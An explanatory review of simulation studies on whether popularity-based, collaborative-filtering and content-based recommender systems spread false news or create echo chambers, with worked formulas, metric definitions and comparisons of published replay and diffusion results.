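# False news and echo chambers under popularity-based, collaborative-filtering and content-based recommenders: what simulation studies find

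## How the recommenders choose, and how exposure is measured

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each person from a collection too large to look through. Shops use these systems to suggest products, streaming services to suggest songs and films, and social networks to fill their feeds with posts and news. Much of what people see online reaches them this way. YouTube said in 2018 that 70% of its views came from recommendations, according to *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021).

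Critics blame recommenders for spreading false news and for echo chambers. False news here means items that fact-checkers, or the designer of a simulation in an artificial setting, have labelled false or misleading. Echo chambers are groups whose members mostly meet views they already share, mainly from one another. Both charges are hard to test on a live platform because outsiders seldom get the data, observation periods are short and few results can be reproduced, as Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. Researchers have therefore turned to simulation. They take real or invented users, change the recommender that chooses what those users see, and measure the results. Everything else can stay fixed, but the results depend on the designer's assumptions, and published rankings of the algorithms conflict.

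The term "recommender" covers several quite different calculations, which a small example can illustrate. Eight people have shared four news items. R1, R2 and R3 are true, and F is false.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shared | shared | | |
| B | shared | shared | | shared |
| C | shared | | shared | |
| D | | shared | shared | |
| Four others, each | | | | shared |

A has already shared R1 and R2, so the only candidates for A's next recommendation are R3 and F.

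### Popularity-based recommendation and random choice

The simplest rule just counts:

score(i) = number of people who shared item i

F has five shares and R3 has two, so the popularity-based recommender recommends F to A. It also recommends F to C and D, because it is non-personalised and gives everyone the same ranking, minus the items they have already shared. Four of F's five shares come from people who have nothing in common with A, but the recommender still counts them in full.

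Studies differ in which shares they count. *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination* (Pathak, Spezzano and Pera, 2023) recommends the most-shared items in its whole dataset. *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) uses recent engagement instead. In its step-by-step simulation, an item's engagement decays exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step, which halves it roughly every seven steps. With this decay, if F's five shares in the example were all 14 steps old, they would count as about 1.2 shares, and two fresh shares would put R3 ahead.

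Random choice serves as the baseline. Every item that A has not yet shared has the same chance of being recommended, so A receives F half the time. Over many users and long lists, the proportion of false items among random recommendations is about the same as among the items available, because the recommender ignores who shared what. *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* (Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador, 2021) includes a random recommender for this reason.

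### Collaborative filtering

User-based collaborative filtering recommends what the people most similar to A have shared. It needs a number for similarity, and a common choice is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point the same way. For non-negative vectors it runs from 0 to 1. With a record of shares, each person's vector holds a 1 for every item that person shared and a 0 for every other item, and the cosine reduces to

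sim(A, B) = items both shared / √(items A shared × items B shared)

A and B have two items in common, A shared two and B shared three, so their similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. A's similarity to C is 1/√4, or 0.50, and to D it is the same. The four others have a similarity of 0. The recommender then keeps A's k most similar users, known as neighbours, and adds up the similarities of those who shared the item:

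score(A, i) = sum of sim(A, v)^q over the neighbours v who shared i

Fernández and colleagues use this form, with the exponent q set to 1, 2 or 3. With q = 1 and one neighbour, only B counts, so F scores 0.82, R3 scores 0, and A gets F. With the same q and three neighbours, C and D also count. F still scores 0.82, but R3 now scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so A gets R3.

Nothing about A or the news changed between those two results. Raising q to 2 puts F first again, at 0.67 against 0.50, because squaring shrinks the weak similarities of C and D much more than the strong similarity of B. Fernández and colleagues also tried replacing the cosine with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users shared divided by the number either shared. With that index and q = 1, the two candidates tie at 0.67.

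The parameter k is also defined in more than one way. Fernández and colleagues take the k people closest to A overall, whereas *Trust your neighbors*, a survey of these methods by Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021), takes the k closest among those who responded to the item in question. With k = 2, the overall version recommends F because it includes only one of C and D along with B, while the per-item version recommends R3 because it counts both C and D. The direction of all these switches depends on the example, but in general a setting that a paper mentions once, in a table of parameters, can decide whether the false item comes first.

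The formula textbooks usually give for user-based filtering is different and was made for star ratings. It predicts a rating as a weighted average, multiplying each neighbour's rating by that neighbour's similarity, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the similarities. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues work through a film that one neighbour, with similarity 0.75, gave five stars and another, with similarity 0.15, gave three. The prediction is (0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 3) / 0.90, or about 4.67. This average cannot rank shared items, because every share counts as 1. Any item that some neighbour shared would score exactly 1, and F and R3 would tie whatever the similarities. The plain sum avoids this problem. Pathak and colleagues and Jakobsen and colleagues both built their collaborative filters in the LensKit software library, whose documentation, *k-NN Collaborative Filtering*, describes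 the sum as the usual design for clicks and purchases.

Item-based collaborative filtering compares items instead of people. Two items are similar if the same people tend to share both:

sim(i, j) = people who shared both / √(people who shared i × people who shared j)

score(A, i) = sum of sim(i, j) over the items j that A has shared

R3 has one sharer in common with R1 (C) and one with R2 (D). Each similarity is 1/√(2 × 3), or 0.41, for a total of 0.82. F also has one sharer in common with each of A's items, B in both cases. But five people shared F, so each similarity is 1/√(5 × 3), or 0.26, for a total of 0.52. R3 has the higher total, so the recommender shows R3 to A.

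This result depends on the four outsiders, who have no connection to A. Without them, B is F's only sharer, each similarity rises to 1/√3, or 0.58, and F ranks first with a score of 1.15. Their four shares therefore raise F in the popularity ranking but lower it in the item-based one. The division in the similarity score provides some defence against viral falsehoods, but it would hold back a true story that went viral outside A's circle just as much. It also gives no protection against a false item that circulates mainly among people who share what A shares.

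Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers for hidden traits (Pathak and colleagues use 40). It multiplies a user's list by an item's list entry by entry and sums the results. It chooses the numbers so that these sums come as close as possible to the recorded shares. A high sum for an item the user has not yet shared counts as predicted interest.

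### Content-based filtering

Content-based filtering leaves other people's behaviour out altogether. It describes each item by a vector, describes the user by a vector of the same kind, and ranks items by the cosine between the two:

score(A, i) = cosine(profile of A, vector of i)

The vectors can come from the articles' text. Pathak and colleagues use TF-IDF, a standard scheme that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in an article and less weight the more articles it occurs in. They build each user's profile from the articles the user has shared. Jakobsen and colleagues simulate items without text. Each item has a topic vector, a list of numbers for how much it concerns each topic, and each artificial user has a matching list of preferences.

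Suppose there are two topics, health and politics, and A cares only about health, with the profile (1, 0). R3 has the topic vector (0.8, 0.6) and F has (0.6, 0.8). All these vectors have length 1, so each story's cosine with A's profile is the first number in its vector. R3 scores 0.8 and F scores 0.6, so A gets R3. Suppose F, the false story, is then rewritten to be almost entirely about health but remains just as false. Its vector is now (0.96, 0.28), so it scores 0.96 and A gets F instead.

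Nikolakopoulos and colleagues concede that an item's content is often not enough to determine its quality, and they count collaborative filtering's reliance on the judgement of peers as an advantage. This argument is fair for films that people have rated with stars. It is much weaker for a log of shares, where B's share of F enters the table as a 1 whether B checked the story, believed it on sight or passed it on as a joke.

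*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses one formula for popularity, content-based filtering and matrix factorisation. The score is a list of the user's preferences multiplied by a list of the item's attributes, and the methods differ only in where the lists come from. For popularity, every user's list is the single number 1 and every item's list is its share count. Neither this formula nor the neighbour formulas above include a term for truth. If a fact-checker had mislabelled the items, so that R3 was false and F was true, every score in the example would stay the same.

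So when a simulation finds that a recommender favours false news, the cause must be something correlated with falsehood. False items may attract more shares, for example, or the people who believe them may have similar histories. In some studies this correlation comes from real data, while in others the designer builds it in. Jakobsen and colleagues, for instance, start every false item with an engagement of 1.5 and every real one with 1.0.

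### Measuring exposure to false news

The most direct measure of exposure is the misinformation count, which is the share of a user's recommendations that are false, averaged over users. If four of a user's ten recommendations are false, that user's count is 0.4. Fernández and colleagues proposed the measure in this form, and Pathak and colleagues apply it to lists of ten. Jakobsen and colleagues use the same name for the number of false items, and their averages lie between 10.6 and 13.6 per user. Each user in their simulation receives ten recommendations per step, so these figures are neither shares nor counts from a single list, and they can't be compared with a share such as 0.4.

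A count is also hard to interpret without knowing how much false news there was to recommend. Of the 542 political news items that Pathak and colleagues work with, 322 are fake, or 59%. In their collection of health news it is 472 of 1,690, or 28%. Jakobsen and colleagues set the share at 10%. A count of 0.3 would be low for the political items and alarming in the simulation. The misinformation ratio difference corrects for this by subtracting a baseline:

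ratio difference = false share of the recommendations − baseline false share, averaged over users

From here on, every value is recommendations minus baseline, so a positive value means that the recommender over-recommends false news. Jakobsen and colleagues subtract in the same order. Fernández and colleagues and Pathak and colleagues subtract the recommendations from the baseline, so a positive value in their papers means that the recommender under-recommends false news. If half of every user's history is false and a recommender fills the whole list with false items, they report −0.5, while this report gives +0.5. Anyone who copies the three papers' figures into one table without changing signs will get some of the conclusions backwards.

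Changing the signs still does not make the figures comparable, because the baselines differ too. Fernández and colleagues and Pathak and colleagues use the user's own history as the baseline, meaning the past shares from which the recommender learned. Jakobsen and colleagues use the overall proportion of misinformation in the simulation. Pathak and colleagues define a superspreader as someone whose past shares are at least 60% false. If a superspreader's past shares are exactly 60% false, the recommended list is 40% false, and 10% of all available items are false, the ratio difference is −0.2 against the user's history and +0.3 against the pool of available items. Both numbers are correct, because the list has a lower proportion of false items than the user's history but a higher one than the pool.

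The result for a random recommender helps show which baseline a study used. Random choice cannot favour false items, so its result should be near zero when measured against the pool of available items, and in the simulation by Jakobsen and colleagues it is 0.002. The result can be further from zero when measured against users' histories. In the unfiltered Twitter data of Fernández and colleagues, random lists have a ratio difference of −0.031, which makes random choice look protective. This is because the study selected users who had posted or retweeted false claims, mostly about COVID-19, so their histories averaged about 3% false items, while random lists contained about 0.1%. The history baseline is suited to testing whether a recommender makes someone's news diet worse than it was, but the pool is better for testing whether it favours false items over the true ones it could have offered.

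An average over users can hide whether one false story reaches everybody or hundreds of false stories reach a few people each. Fernández and colleagues therefore add a third measure, the misinformation Gini, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when recommendations are spread about equally over many different false items. (The ordinary Gini coefficient used in income statistics is instead high when the distribution is unequal.) Pathak and colleagues also measure usefulness, since a recommender could avoid false news by suggesting things nobody wants. They use the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a score given to each user's list. The score is 1 if the first item relevant to the user is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

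All of these describe lists. The remaining two measures concern what people go on to do. Jakobsen and colleagues borrow the infection rate from epidemiology:

infection rate = users currently infected / all users × 100%

Each simulated user starts out susceptible, becomes exposed when they see a false item, and becomes infected when they engage with one. After 40 steps, an infected user may go back to being exposed or susceptible. The infection rate is therefore the share of users infected at a given step. If it stays at 30% among 200 users, the same 60 users might be infected throughout, or a different 60 every few dozen steps. A user who engages with twenty false items counts the same as a user who engages with only one.

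Pathak and colleagues measure expected spread, the average percentage of the network that ends up sharing a given false item. They start with everyone whose top-ten list contains the item, then run a diffusion model (a simulation of how sharing passes from people to their followers) until nobody new shares it. They run each model 100 times and average the results because the outcome depends partly on chance. The percentage includes the people who started the process, so in their political network of 1,028 users, an item that appears in 100 lists has a spread of at least 9.7% before any follower shares it. Expected spread therefore partly reflects how many lists contain the item, and it assumes that everyone who is recommended the item shares it.

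In the eight-person example, spread and infection rate can differ widely. If A takes the recommendation and shares F, six of the eight people have shared it, so the spread is 75% and can never fall. But if the four outsiders shared F long ago and have since become susceptible again, only A and B are infected, and the infection rate is 25%.

### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and homogenisation

Whether recommendation narrows people's view or makes them alike is a separate question from exposure to false news, and researchers define its terms inconsistently. Lucherini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of algorithmic systems and found that each one on filter bubbles had its own definition and metric. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in empirical research in general. Of the 40 studies it analysed, some looked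 for the bubble in what the algorithm shows, others in what users click and consume, and others in what users come to prefer. A recommender could easily produce one of these without the others. For instance, a reader may ignore a narrow list, or keep clicking the same few things in a wide one.

The most practical definition of *filter bubble* is a narrowing of what one person is shown, caused by personalisation. Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles echo chambers and rabbit holes to feedback loops* includes a 2022 definition that almost specifies how to measure one: "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". To show a filter bubble, a simulation has to record how varied each user's list is (in topics, sources or political leaning) at the start and again later. It also has to run the same users with a recommender that does not personalise, because otherwise a shrinking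 supply of items would look like a bubble.

*Echo chamber* refers to a group and who its members hear from. Albert and colleagues distinguish echo chambers, which people produce by choosing congenial content and company, from filter bubbles, which a recommender produces. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since a recommender that suggests accounts to follow helps people choose their company. The more practical difference is in how they are measured. To find an echo chamber, a simulation must give its users opinions, track whose posts reach whom, and calculate how much of what each person sees both agrees with their opinion and comes from inside the group.

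The measures of false news do none of this. Jakobsen and colleagues aimed to study echo chambers as well as misinformation, and they read a positive ratio difference as a sign that a recommender may be amplifying them. That inference is weak, because the ratio difference can be high without a closed group. In the example, it would be high under popularity-based recommendation, which sends the same false item to A, C and D, yet there is no closed group and most of the shares behind the item come from strangers.

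Homogenisation means that different users come to consume the same items. The usual measure is again the Jaccard index, this time between the sets of items that two people have consumed, averaged over pairs. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, and Barlacchi and colleagues both use this measure. In the example, A's average overlap with the other seven people is 0.19. It rises to 0.26 if A shares R3, and to 0.40 if A shares F, because sharing F increases A's overlap with the four outsiders as well as with B.

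Chaney and colleagues distinguish between all users becoming more alike and each user becoming more like the few who were initially most similar to them. This distinction matters for echo chambers because when a population splits into two camps, people become more like their neighbours while the overlap between the camps shrinks, so the average similarity across all pairs could stay the same.

Narrowing and sameness can move in opposite directions. In the earlier version of F that is mostly about politics, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), the popularity-based recommender gives F to A, whose profile is entirely about health. A's reading becomes more varied but also more like everyone else's, which is homogenisation without a filter bubble.

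Measurements taken only at the end of a simulation can also miss changes during it. Many simulations include a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes the data for the next recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues built such a loop on records of online shopping and music listening, and varied how often users accept recommendations. At the end, users in runs with higher acceptance rates often had more varied consumption. But within each run, where the acceptance rate was fixed, individuals' consumption became less varied over time for every recommender they tried.

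## Replaying past sharing data: how many false items each algorithm recommends

In the simplest simulations, a researcher trains each algorithm on a fixed record of what people shared, generates a list of new items for each person and counts the false ones. Nobody sees or reacts to the lists, so these simulations leave out the feedback loop. Fernández and colleagues released a replay of this kind as a preprint in 2021, and knew of no earlier one that dealt with false news. Miriam Fernández presented the study at the Web Science Conference in 2024 under a slightly different title, according to the Knowledge Media Institute's *KMi’s Prof. Fernandez insightful presentation at WEBSCI’24* (2024). Later replays support only some of the preprint's numbers.

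### The Twitter data and the resampled histories

Fernández and colleagues started from 476 tweets that fact-checkers had labelled false in a database on COVID-19. They took the accounts that posted these tweets and a random sample of up to 20 retweeters per tweet, and downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each account. They then searched these timelines for 59,525 false claims drawn from four collections of fact-checks. They kept only English items and, among those not labelled false, only items with links. This left 2,921 users, 1,014,004 items and 1,116,658 shares. Each user had shared between 1 and 15 false items. Items that matched no known false claim count as neutral, so a false story that no fact-checker had looked at would be counted as neutral too.

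False items are very rare in these data. To create other situations, the researchers set a target share of false items and randomly dropped items from each user's history until it roughly matched the target. At a target of 0.2, a user with 3 false and 400 neutral items would keep all 3 false items and 12 of the neutral ones. The researchers used targets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, plus the full data without any adjustment. Dropping items removed most of the data, leaving 33,065 shares at 0.2, 10,084 at 0.5 and 3,909 at 0.8.

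Bellogín and Deldjoo (2021), in *Simulations for novel problems in recommendation*, discuss this procedure and describe the ratio as the proportion of users who share false items, but their printed algorithm applies the ratio to each user's own items. Under their description, a ratio of 20% would mean that 80% of users share no false news, whereas in these data every user has shared some. They also warn that resampling can introduce new biases and that the field has no agreed test of when resampled data are still realistic, and both warnings apply here.

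### False items in the top ten

The table gives the false share of the ten items each algorithm recommends, averaged over users, with typical settings.

| | No control | Target 0.2 | Target 0.5 | Target 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.131 | 0.757 |
| Popularity-based | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.040 | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Item-based | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.112 | 0.627 |
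| User-based | 0.054 | 0.213 | 0.235 | 0.766 |
| Users' own histories | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The last row gives the false share of users' histories, calculated from the false share of the recommended lists and the published differences between lists and histories. The resampling missed two of its three targets. Histories with a target of 0.2 were about 14% false, and those with a target of 0.8 were almost entirely false. Rounding probably explains the second miss, because a user with only one false item can have a history that is half false or entirely false, but not 80% false.

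At 0.8, the arithmetic works for the first three algorithms but gives too low a result for the two neighbour methods. These methods probably could not find ten items for every user because they had only about two shares per user to learn from. The count of false items is divided by ten even when a list is shorter, which understates the proportion of false items in short lists. The figures of 0.627 and 0.766 therefore make item-based and user-based filtering look better than they are.

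Popularity-based recommendation and matrix factorisation fill nearly the whole list with false items at every target ratio. Fernández and colleagues attribute matrix factorisation's result to popularity bias, its known tendency to favour items with many interactions. At a target ratio of 0.2, the misinformation Gini is 0.012 for popularity and 0.222 for matrix factorisation, so popularity-based recommendation gives everyone the same few false items while matrix factorisation recommends a wider range.

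### Why popularity goes from worst to nearly harmless

The share of false items in the popularity-based top ten rises from 0.2% with no control to 100% at a target of 0.2. Fernández and colleagues explain that once every user's history contains a substantial share of false items, the most popular items are likely to be false. This is right, but their totals allow a more exact explanation.

In the data at 0.5, half of the 10,084 shares, about 5,040, are of false items. Random lists are 13.1% false, so roughly 755 of the 5,761 items must be false, with an average of 6.7 shares each. The other 5,040 shares are spread over some 5,000 neutral items, or about one share each. Almost every item with more than a couple of shares is false, so a recommender that ranks by share count puts mostly false items at the top.

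Two design decisions produce this gap. The researchers found users through the false tweets they had in common, so many false items had several sharers from the start. The resampling also discards neutral shares while keeping nearly all the false ones. At 0.2, about 3 in every 100 neutral shares remain, so a true story that 100 of these people had shared keeps about three sharers. Fernández and colleagues call the result realistic because false stories often spread very fast. That may be true, but the resampling would make the popularity-based recommender look bad even if false stories were no more viral than true ones.

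In the uncontrolled data, widely shared neutral stories keep all their sharers and take the top places, though not many of them. Under popularity, the proportion of false items rises from 0.002 in the top 10 to 0.098 in the top 20, or about two items in twenty. That is the highest top-20 figure of the five algorithms, ahead of user-based filtering at 0.044 and matrix factorisation at 0.032. A couple of false items must rank just below tenth place, and a platform that showed 20 items would recommend them to almost everyone.

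A second replay helps separate the effect of rarity from that of popularity. For *El impacto de los sistemas de recomendación en la propagación*, a master's thesis that Bellogín supervised, de Paz García (2021) collected tweets connected with 852 articles from the US fact-checking site PolitiFact. De Paz García counted a tweet as false if somebody replied to it with a PolitiFact link. This rule is rough, because people also post such links under tweets that are merely on the same subject. The data contain 6,205 users and 8,721 records, so the typical user has just one record. De Paz García then varied the share of false records from 10% to 90%.

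| False items in the top ten | 10% false | 30% false | 60% false | 90% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.10 | 3.04 | 4.61 | 7.10 |
| Popularity-based | 1.00 | 3.90 | 6.77 | 9.99 |
| Item-based | 1.59 | 3.95 | 4.93 | 8.33 |
| User-based | 1.47 | 4.28 | 4.36 | 7.92 |

Popularity again goes from the best result to the worst as the false share rises. The more informative test comes afterwards, when the thesis adds some 230,000 neutral tweets to the data that are 90% false. False items are now rare, yet the popularity-based top ten still contains 9.99 of them. Each neutral tweet enters the data as a separate item with a single sharer, so it can never become popular. Random choice, meanwhile, falls from 7.10 to 1.00. (Even 1.00 is too high for such a pool, and the thesis apparently averages only over users who received at least one false item, so its lowest figures are best read as upper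 limits.)

A popularity-based recommender is therefore not safe just because false stories are rare. In the uncontrolled Twitter data, neutral stories protected users because they had more sharers than the false ones. Later studies with other data still tend to report unfavorable results for popularity-based recommenders, and Pathak and colleagues (2023) counted them among the methods that contribute most to the spread of false news.

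### Item-based filtering between two baselines

At a target of 0.2, 6.3% of the items that item-based filtering recommends are false, compared with 2.6% for random choice and about 14% in users' own histories. A user who followed the recommendations would therefore get a smaller share of false items than in their own history (a ratio difference of −0.077), but the algorithm still picks false items more than twice as often as chance would (+0.037). Fernández and colleagues use the histories as their baseline and describe the neighbour methods, item-based filtering in particular, as the safer choice. A platform that wanted to know whether its algorithm favours false items over the alternatives would need to compare it with random choice, and would find that it does. The uncontrolled data show the same pattern, with 1.3% false items for item-based filtering, 0.1% for random choice and 3% for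 the histories. At the two higher targets, item-based filtering also recommends a smaller share of false items than random choice, with 11.2% against 13.1% at 0.5 and 62.7% against 75.7% at 0.8, though short lists make the 62.7% look better than it is.

Its low figures are probably due in part to the division in the item similarity score, which in the resampled data makes mainly the false items less likely to be recommended.

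User-based filtering has no such limit. It exceeds the histories by 0.073 at 0.2. It also exceeds them with no control, where 5.4% of its top ten items are false, the highest share of any algorithm. This second result surprised the researchers. The false items also appear early in the list. At 0.2, a user gets about 1.6 in the first five places, 2.1 in the first ten and 2.6 in the first twenty, so someone who reads only the top of the feed sees a larger proportion of false items than someone who scrolls.

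### Neighbourhood size and similarity weight

The number of false items that user-based filtering recommends depends heavily on its settings. Fernández and colleagues varied the number of neighbours k and the exponent q, which controls how much more a close neighbour counts than a distant one.

| User-based filtering, false share of top ten | No control | Target 0.2 | Target 0.5 | Target 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
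| 10 neighbours | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.469 |
| 50 neighbours | 0.055 | 0.213 | 0.235 | 0.766 |
| 100 neighbours | 0.057 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.772 |
| q = 1 | 0.057 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.772 |
| q = 2 | 0.042 | 0.098 | 0.123 | 0.764 |
| q = 3 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.761 |

The rows for 100 neighbours and for q = 1 are identical, which suggests each figure is the worst result across all the other settings rather than an average. Reducing the number of neighbours from 100 to 10 at a target of 0.2 cuts the false share to a fifth.

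This happens because the score sums similarities over neighbours. With very few neighbours, few items were shared by more than one of them, so the ranking depends mostly on who the closest neighbour is. As k grows, items that several neighbours shared rank higher. If the neighbourhood included everyone and all similarities were equal, the sum would be proportional to the number of shares, which is the popularity-based score. In the resampled data, the items with several sharers are the false ones, so adding neighbours moves them up the ranking. A higher q counteracts this, much as a smaller k does.

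This explanation fits the uncontrolled data less well. There, popularity recommends almost no false items in the top ten. A larger neighbourhood should bring user-based filtering closer to that result, but its false share rises from 0.038 to 0.057. With a large neighbourhood, user-based filtering may instead recommend what is popular within a selected group. The study picked its users through the false tweets they had shared, so a user's neighbours could easily be others who had shared the same falsehood.

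The researchers call the results for matrix factorisation inconsistent. With no control, using 20 hidden traits instead of 100 lowers the false share from 0.077 to 0.015, but with control at 0.2, the same change raises it from 0.907 to 0.997. Both results make sense if a model with few traits can represent little beyond overall popularity, because the most popular items include almost no false ones in the first case and are all false in the second.

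Changing k or q has little effect on item-based filtering. But its worst result at 0.2 is 0.136, more than double the 0.063 of the typical configuration, so the choice of similarity measure is the most likely cause of the difference. In this worst case, item-based filtering recommends more false items than user-based filtering with ten neighbours, which reverses their usual ranking.

Fernández and colleagues advise using small neighbourhoods, but De Paz García's thesis does not confirm this as a general rule. When 60% or 90% of the records are false, both neighbour methods in the thesis recommend the most false items with 50 neighbours and the fewest with 100. The share of recommendations that are false also does not show how many users receive any. With 50 neighbours, user-based filtering could recommend items to only 54% of users when 10% of the records were false, and to 31% when 90% were,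 because the others had nobody similar enough. This limits users' exposure to false news, but no platform could use an algorithm that recommends nothing to two thirds of its users.

### A second round, and what the Twitter replay leaves out

Fernández and colleagues tested one step of feedback. Starting from the 0.2 data, they assumed that every user accepts the top three recommendations, added these to the histories and trained the algorithms again. After a round of user-based recommendations, the false share of the next user-based list rises from 0.213 to 0.355. After a round of matrix factorisation, user-based filtering recommends 76% false items, because it is now trained on histories that matrix factorisation has filled with false items. Switching to a safer algorithm would therefore do little at first. The false share for matrix factorisation falls from 0.984 to 0.658 if user-based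 filtering supplied the first round, presumably because some neutral items have by then gained extra sharers. A single step with universal acceptance is far from a full feedback loop, which Jakobsen and colleagues later simulated using both measures. Bellogín and Deldjoo add that resampling ignores the order in which people shared things, which a proper study of feedback would need to preserve.

The replay doesn't test a content-based method either. Every user in it has shared false news about COVID-19, and at each target ratio all users have roughly the same proportion of false items. On a real network a few people share a great deal of false news and most share none, so a typical user's neighbours would have shared much less of it than they have in the replay.

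Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, object that such simulations compare complete algorithms with simple baselines and never vary a single component inside one algorithm. This is a little unfair, since the tests of k, q and the number of traits do vary a single component. But those tests use textbook algorithms, and their results may not carry over to a real platform's ranking system.

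The most practical gap is that Fernández and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They used all their data for training and kept none back to check whether the lists contained anything the users would have wanted. They therefore did not estimate what users would lose under their advice on small neighbourhoods.

### The video replay

Hornig, Pera and Scholtes (2024), in *Misinformation in video recommendations*, also tested recommendation accuracy, using 15,070 YouTube videos related to five conspiracy theories, including flat earth and chemtrails. Of these videos, 1.3% promote misinformation, 2.6% debunk it and the rest are neutral. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.83 assigned most of the labels. Hornig and colleagues held back a tenth of the data and scored how near the top of each list the held-back videos appeared, from 0 to 1.

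Both neighbour methods scored above 0.9 for accuracy, while plain matrix factorisation and the popularity baseline stayed below 0.2. The neighbour methods also recommended a low share of false items, so the two goals did not conflict in these data. This is encouraging but may not hold for human viewers. The viewing records come from automated accounts that clicked on the first video YouTube recommended, and this scripted behaviour is probably much easier to predict than a person's.

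The misinformation score is the average over a list in which each promoting video counts as +1, each debunking video as −1 and each neutral one as 0, so it does not measure the share of false videos. Item-based filtering scored below −0.15, while plain matrix factorisation and random choice were both within 0.05 of zero. A list of ten with two debunking videos and no promoting ones scores −0.2, and so does a list of ten with four debunking and two promoting ones. The score can therefore improve while exposure to false videos increases. Random choice recommends very few false items in the Twitter data but is among the worst performers here because its lists are nearly all neutral, which keeps its score near zero.

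With that reservation, item-based filtering does comparatively well in both replays, and plain matrix factorisation does badly. Popularity-based recommendation also does better than matrix factorisation in both, provided the video data are compared with the uncontrolled Twitter data, where false items are similarly rare. The popular videos were those popular with the automated accounts, not the most-watched on YouTube. The results differ mainly on user-based filtering, which has the highest false share in the uncontrolled Twitter data but is one of the better methods for video.

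Hornig and colleagues also tested several variants of matrix factorisation, whose scores covered almost the whole range. Deep matrix factorisation, which replaces the simple multiplication of traits with a neural network, scored below −0.15, as item-based filtering did. De Paz García found a similar spread, from 7.52 to 9.69 false items in the top ten when 90% of the records were false. A general conclusion about matrix factorisation is therefore of little use unless it specifies the variant.

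## Following false news through a network after it is recommended

The replays only count the false items in people's lists. In 2023, Pathak and colleagues made top-ten lists for two groups of Twitter users, then also simulated how the false items in those lists would spread from the recipients to their followers. Popularity-based recommendation put relatively few false items in the lists, but those items spread further than under almost any other method.

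### The two datasets and the lists

The first dataset covers political news that PolitiFact judged fake or real. It records who shared each item on Twitter and who follows whom. The full collection has 295,469 users, but most had shared too little to train a recommender, so the researchers kept only those who had shared at least eight items. That left 1,028 users, 542 items (322 of them false), 20,265 shares and 3,021 follow links. About 56% of the shares are of false items.

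The second dataset, HealthStory, contains health news from media outlets. It has 5,406 users, 1,690 items, 120,124 shares and 4,102 follow links. Reviewers scored each story from 0 to 5, and the 472 stories that scored below 3 count as false, which is a looser test than a fact-checker's verdict. False items account for a quarter of the shares.

Keeping only the most active sharers removes most of the people who would have seen their posts, which leaves few connections in the network. The average PolitiFact user follows about three others in the data, while the average HealthStory user follows fewer than one. At least 1,304 HealthStory users follow nobody in the data, so a story can reach them only through the recommender.

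The researchers compared seven algorithms. Five were of the same kinds that Fernández and colleagues tested: random choice, popularity, user-based filtering, item-based filtering and matrix factorisation. The other two were content-based filtering on the articles' text and a trust-network method, a form of matrix factorisation that ties each user's hidden traits to those of the accounts they follow.

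For the first stage, Pathak and colleagues held back each user's latest share, trained the algorithms on the rest and generated the recommendation lists. In both datasets, the two neighbour methods and matrix factorisation recommended significantly more false items than popularity, content-based filtering or the trust-network method. Their lists had about the same share of false items as the users' own histories, so their ratio difference was near zero. Content-based filtering reduced the false share most compared with the users' histories, followed closely by the trust-network method. Pathak and colleagues attribute content-based filtering's low count of false items to the way it matches content. This explanation is incomplete, because matching words favours true articles only if true and false articles in the data are worded differently, and they do not identify such a difference.

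### How the diffusion models work

The second stage starts from the seed users, the people whose recommendation lists contain a given false item. A diffusion model then determines who shares it after them.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), set out the two standard models. The linear threshold model represents peer pressure:

1. Each user gets a random threshold between 0 and 1, which stays the same for the whole run.
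2. At each step, the model calculates what fraction of the people a user follows have shared the item.
3. The user shares it if that fraction reaches the threshold.
4. The process repeats until a step produces no new sharers.

In the independent cascade model, each sharer acts separately:

1. A new sharer gets one chance to win over each follower who has not yet shared the item.
2. The chance of success is usually 1 divided by the number of people that follower follows.
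3. After a failure, the same sharer cannot try that follower again, but other sharers still can.
4. Anyone won over gets their own chances at the next step, until no chances remain.

Suppose a user follows four people, two of whom have shared the item. Under the threshold model, the user shares it if their threshold is 0.5 or lower, which has a probability of 50%. Under the cascade model, each of the two sharers has a 25% chance of getting the user to share it, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75², or 44%.

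The third model, the node profile threshold model, uses the threshold rule but also compares the item with the user's past shares. At each step, a small fraction of users (a rate of 0.001) also start sharing without influence from others.

### How far the false items spread

The table gives expected spread in per cent, with the seed users included.

| | PolitiFact, threshold | PolitiFact, cascade | PolitiFact, profile | HealthStory, threshold | HealthStory, cascade | HealthStory, profile |
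|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity-based | 52.36 | 73.31 | 69.78 | 28.04 | 46.03 | 54.51 |
| Trust-network | 36.02 | 64.34 | 60.53 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Matrix factorisation | 14.94 | 56.34 | 51.27 | 1.87 | 40.83 | 38.14 |
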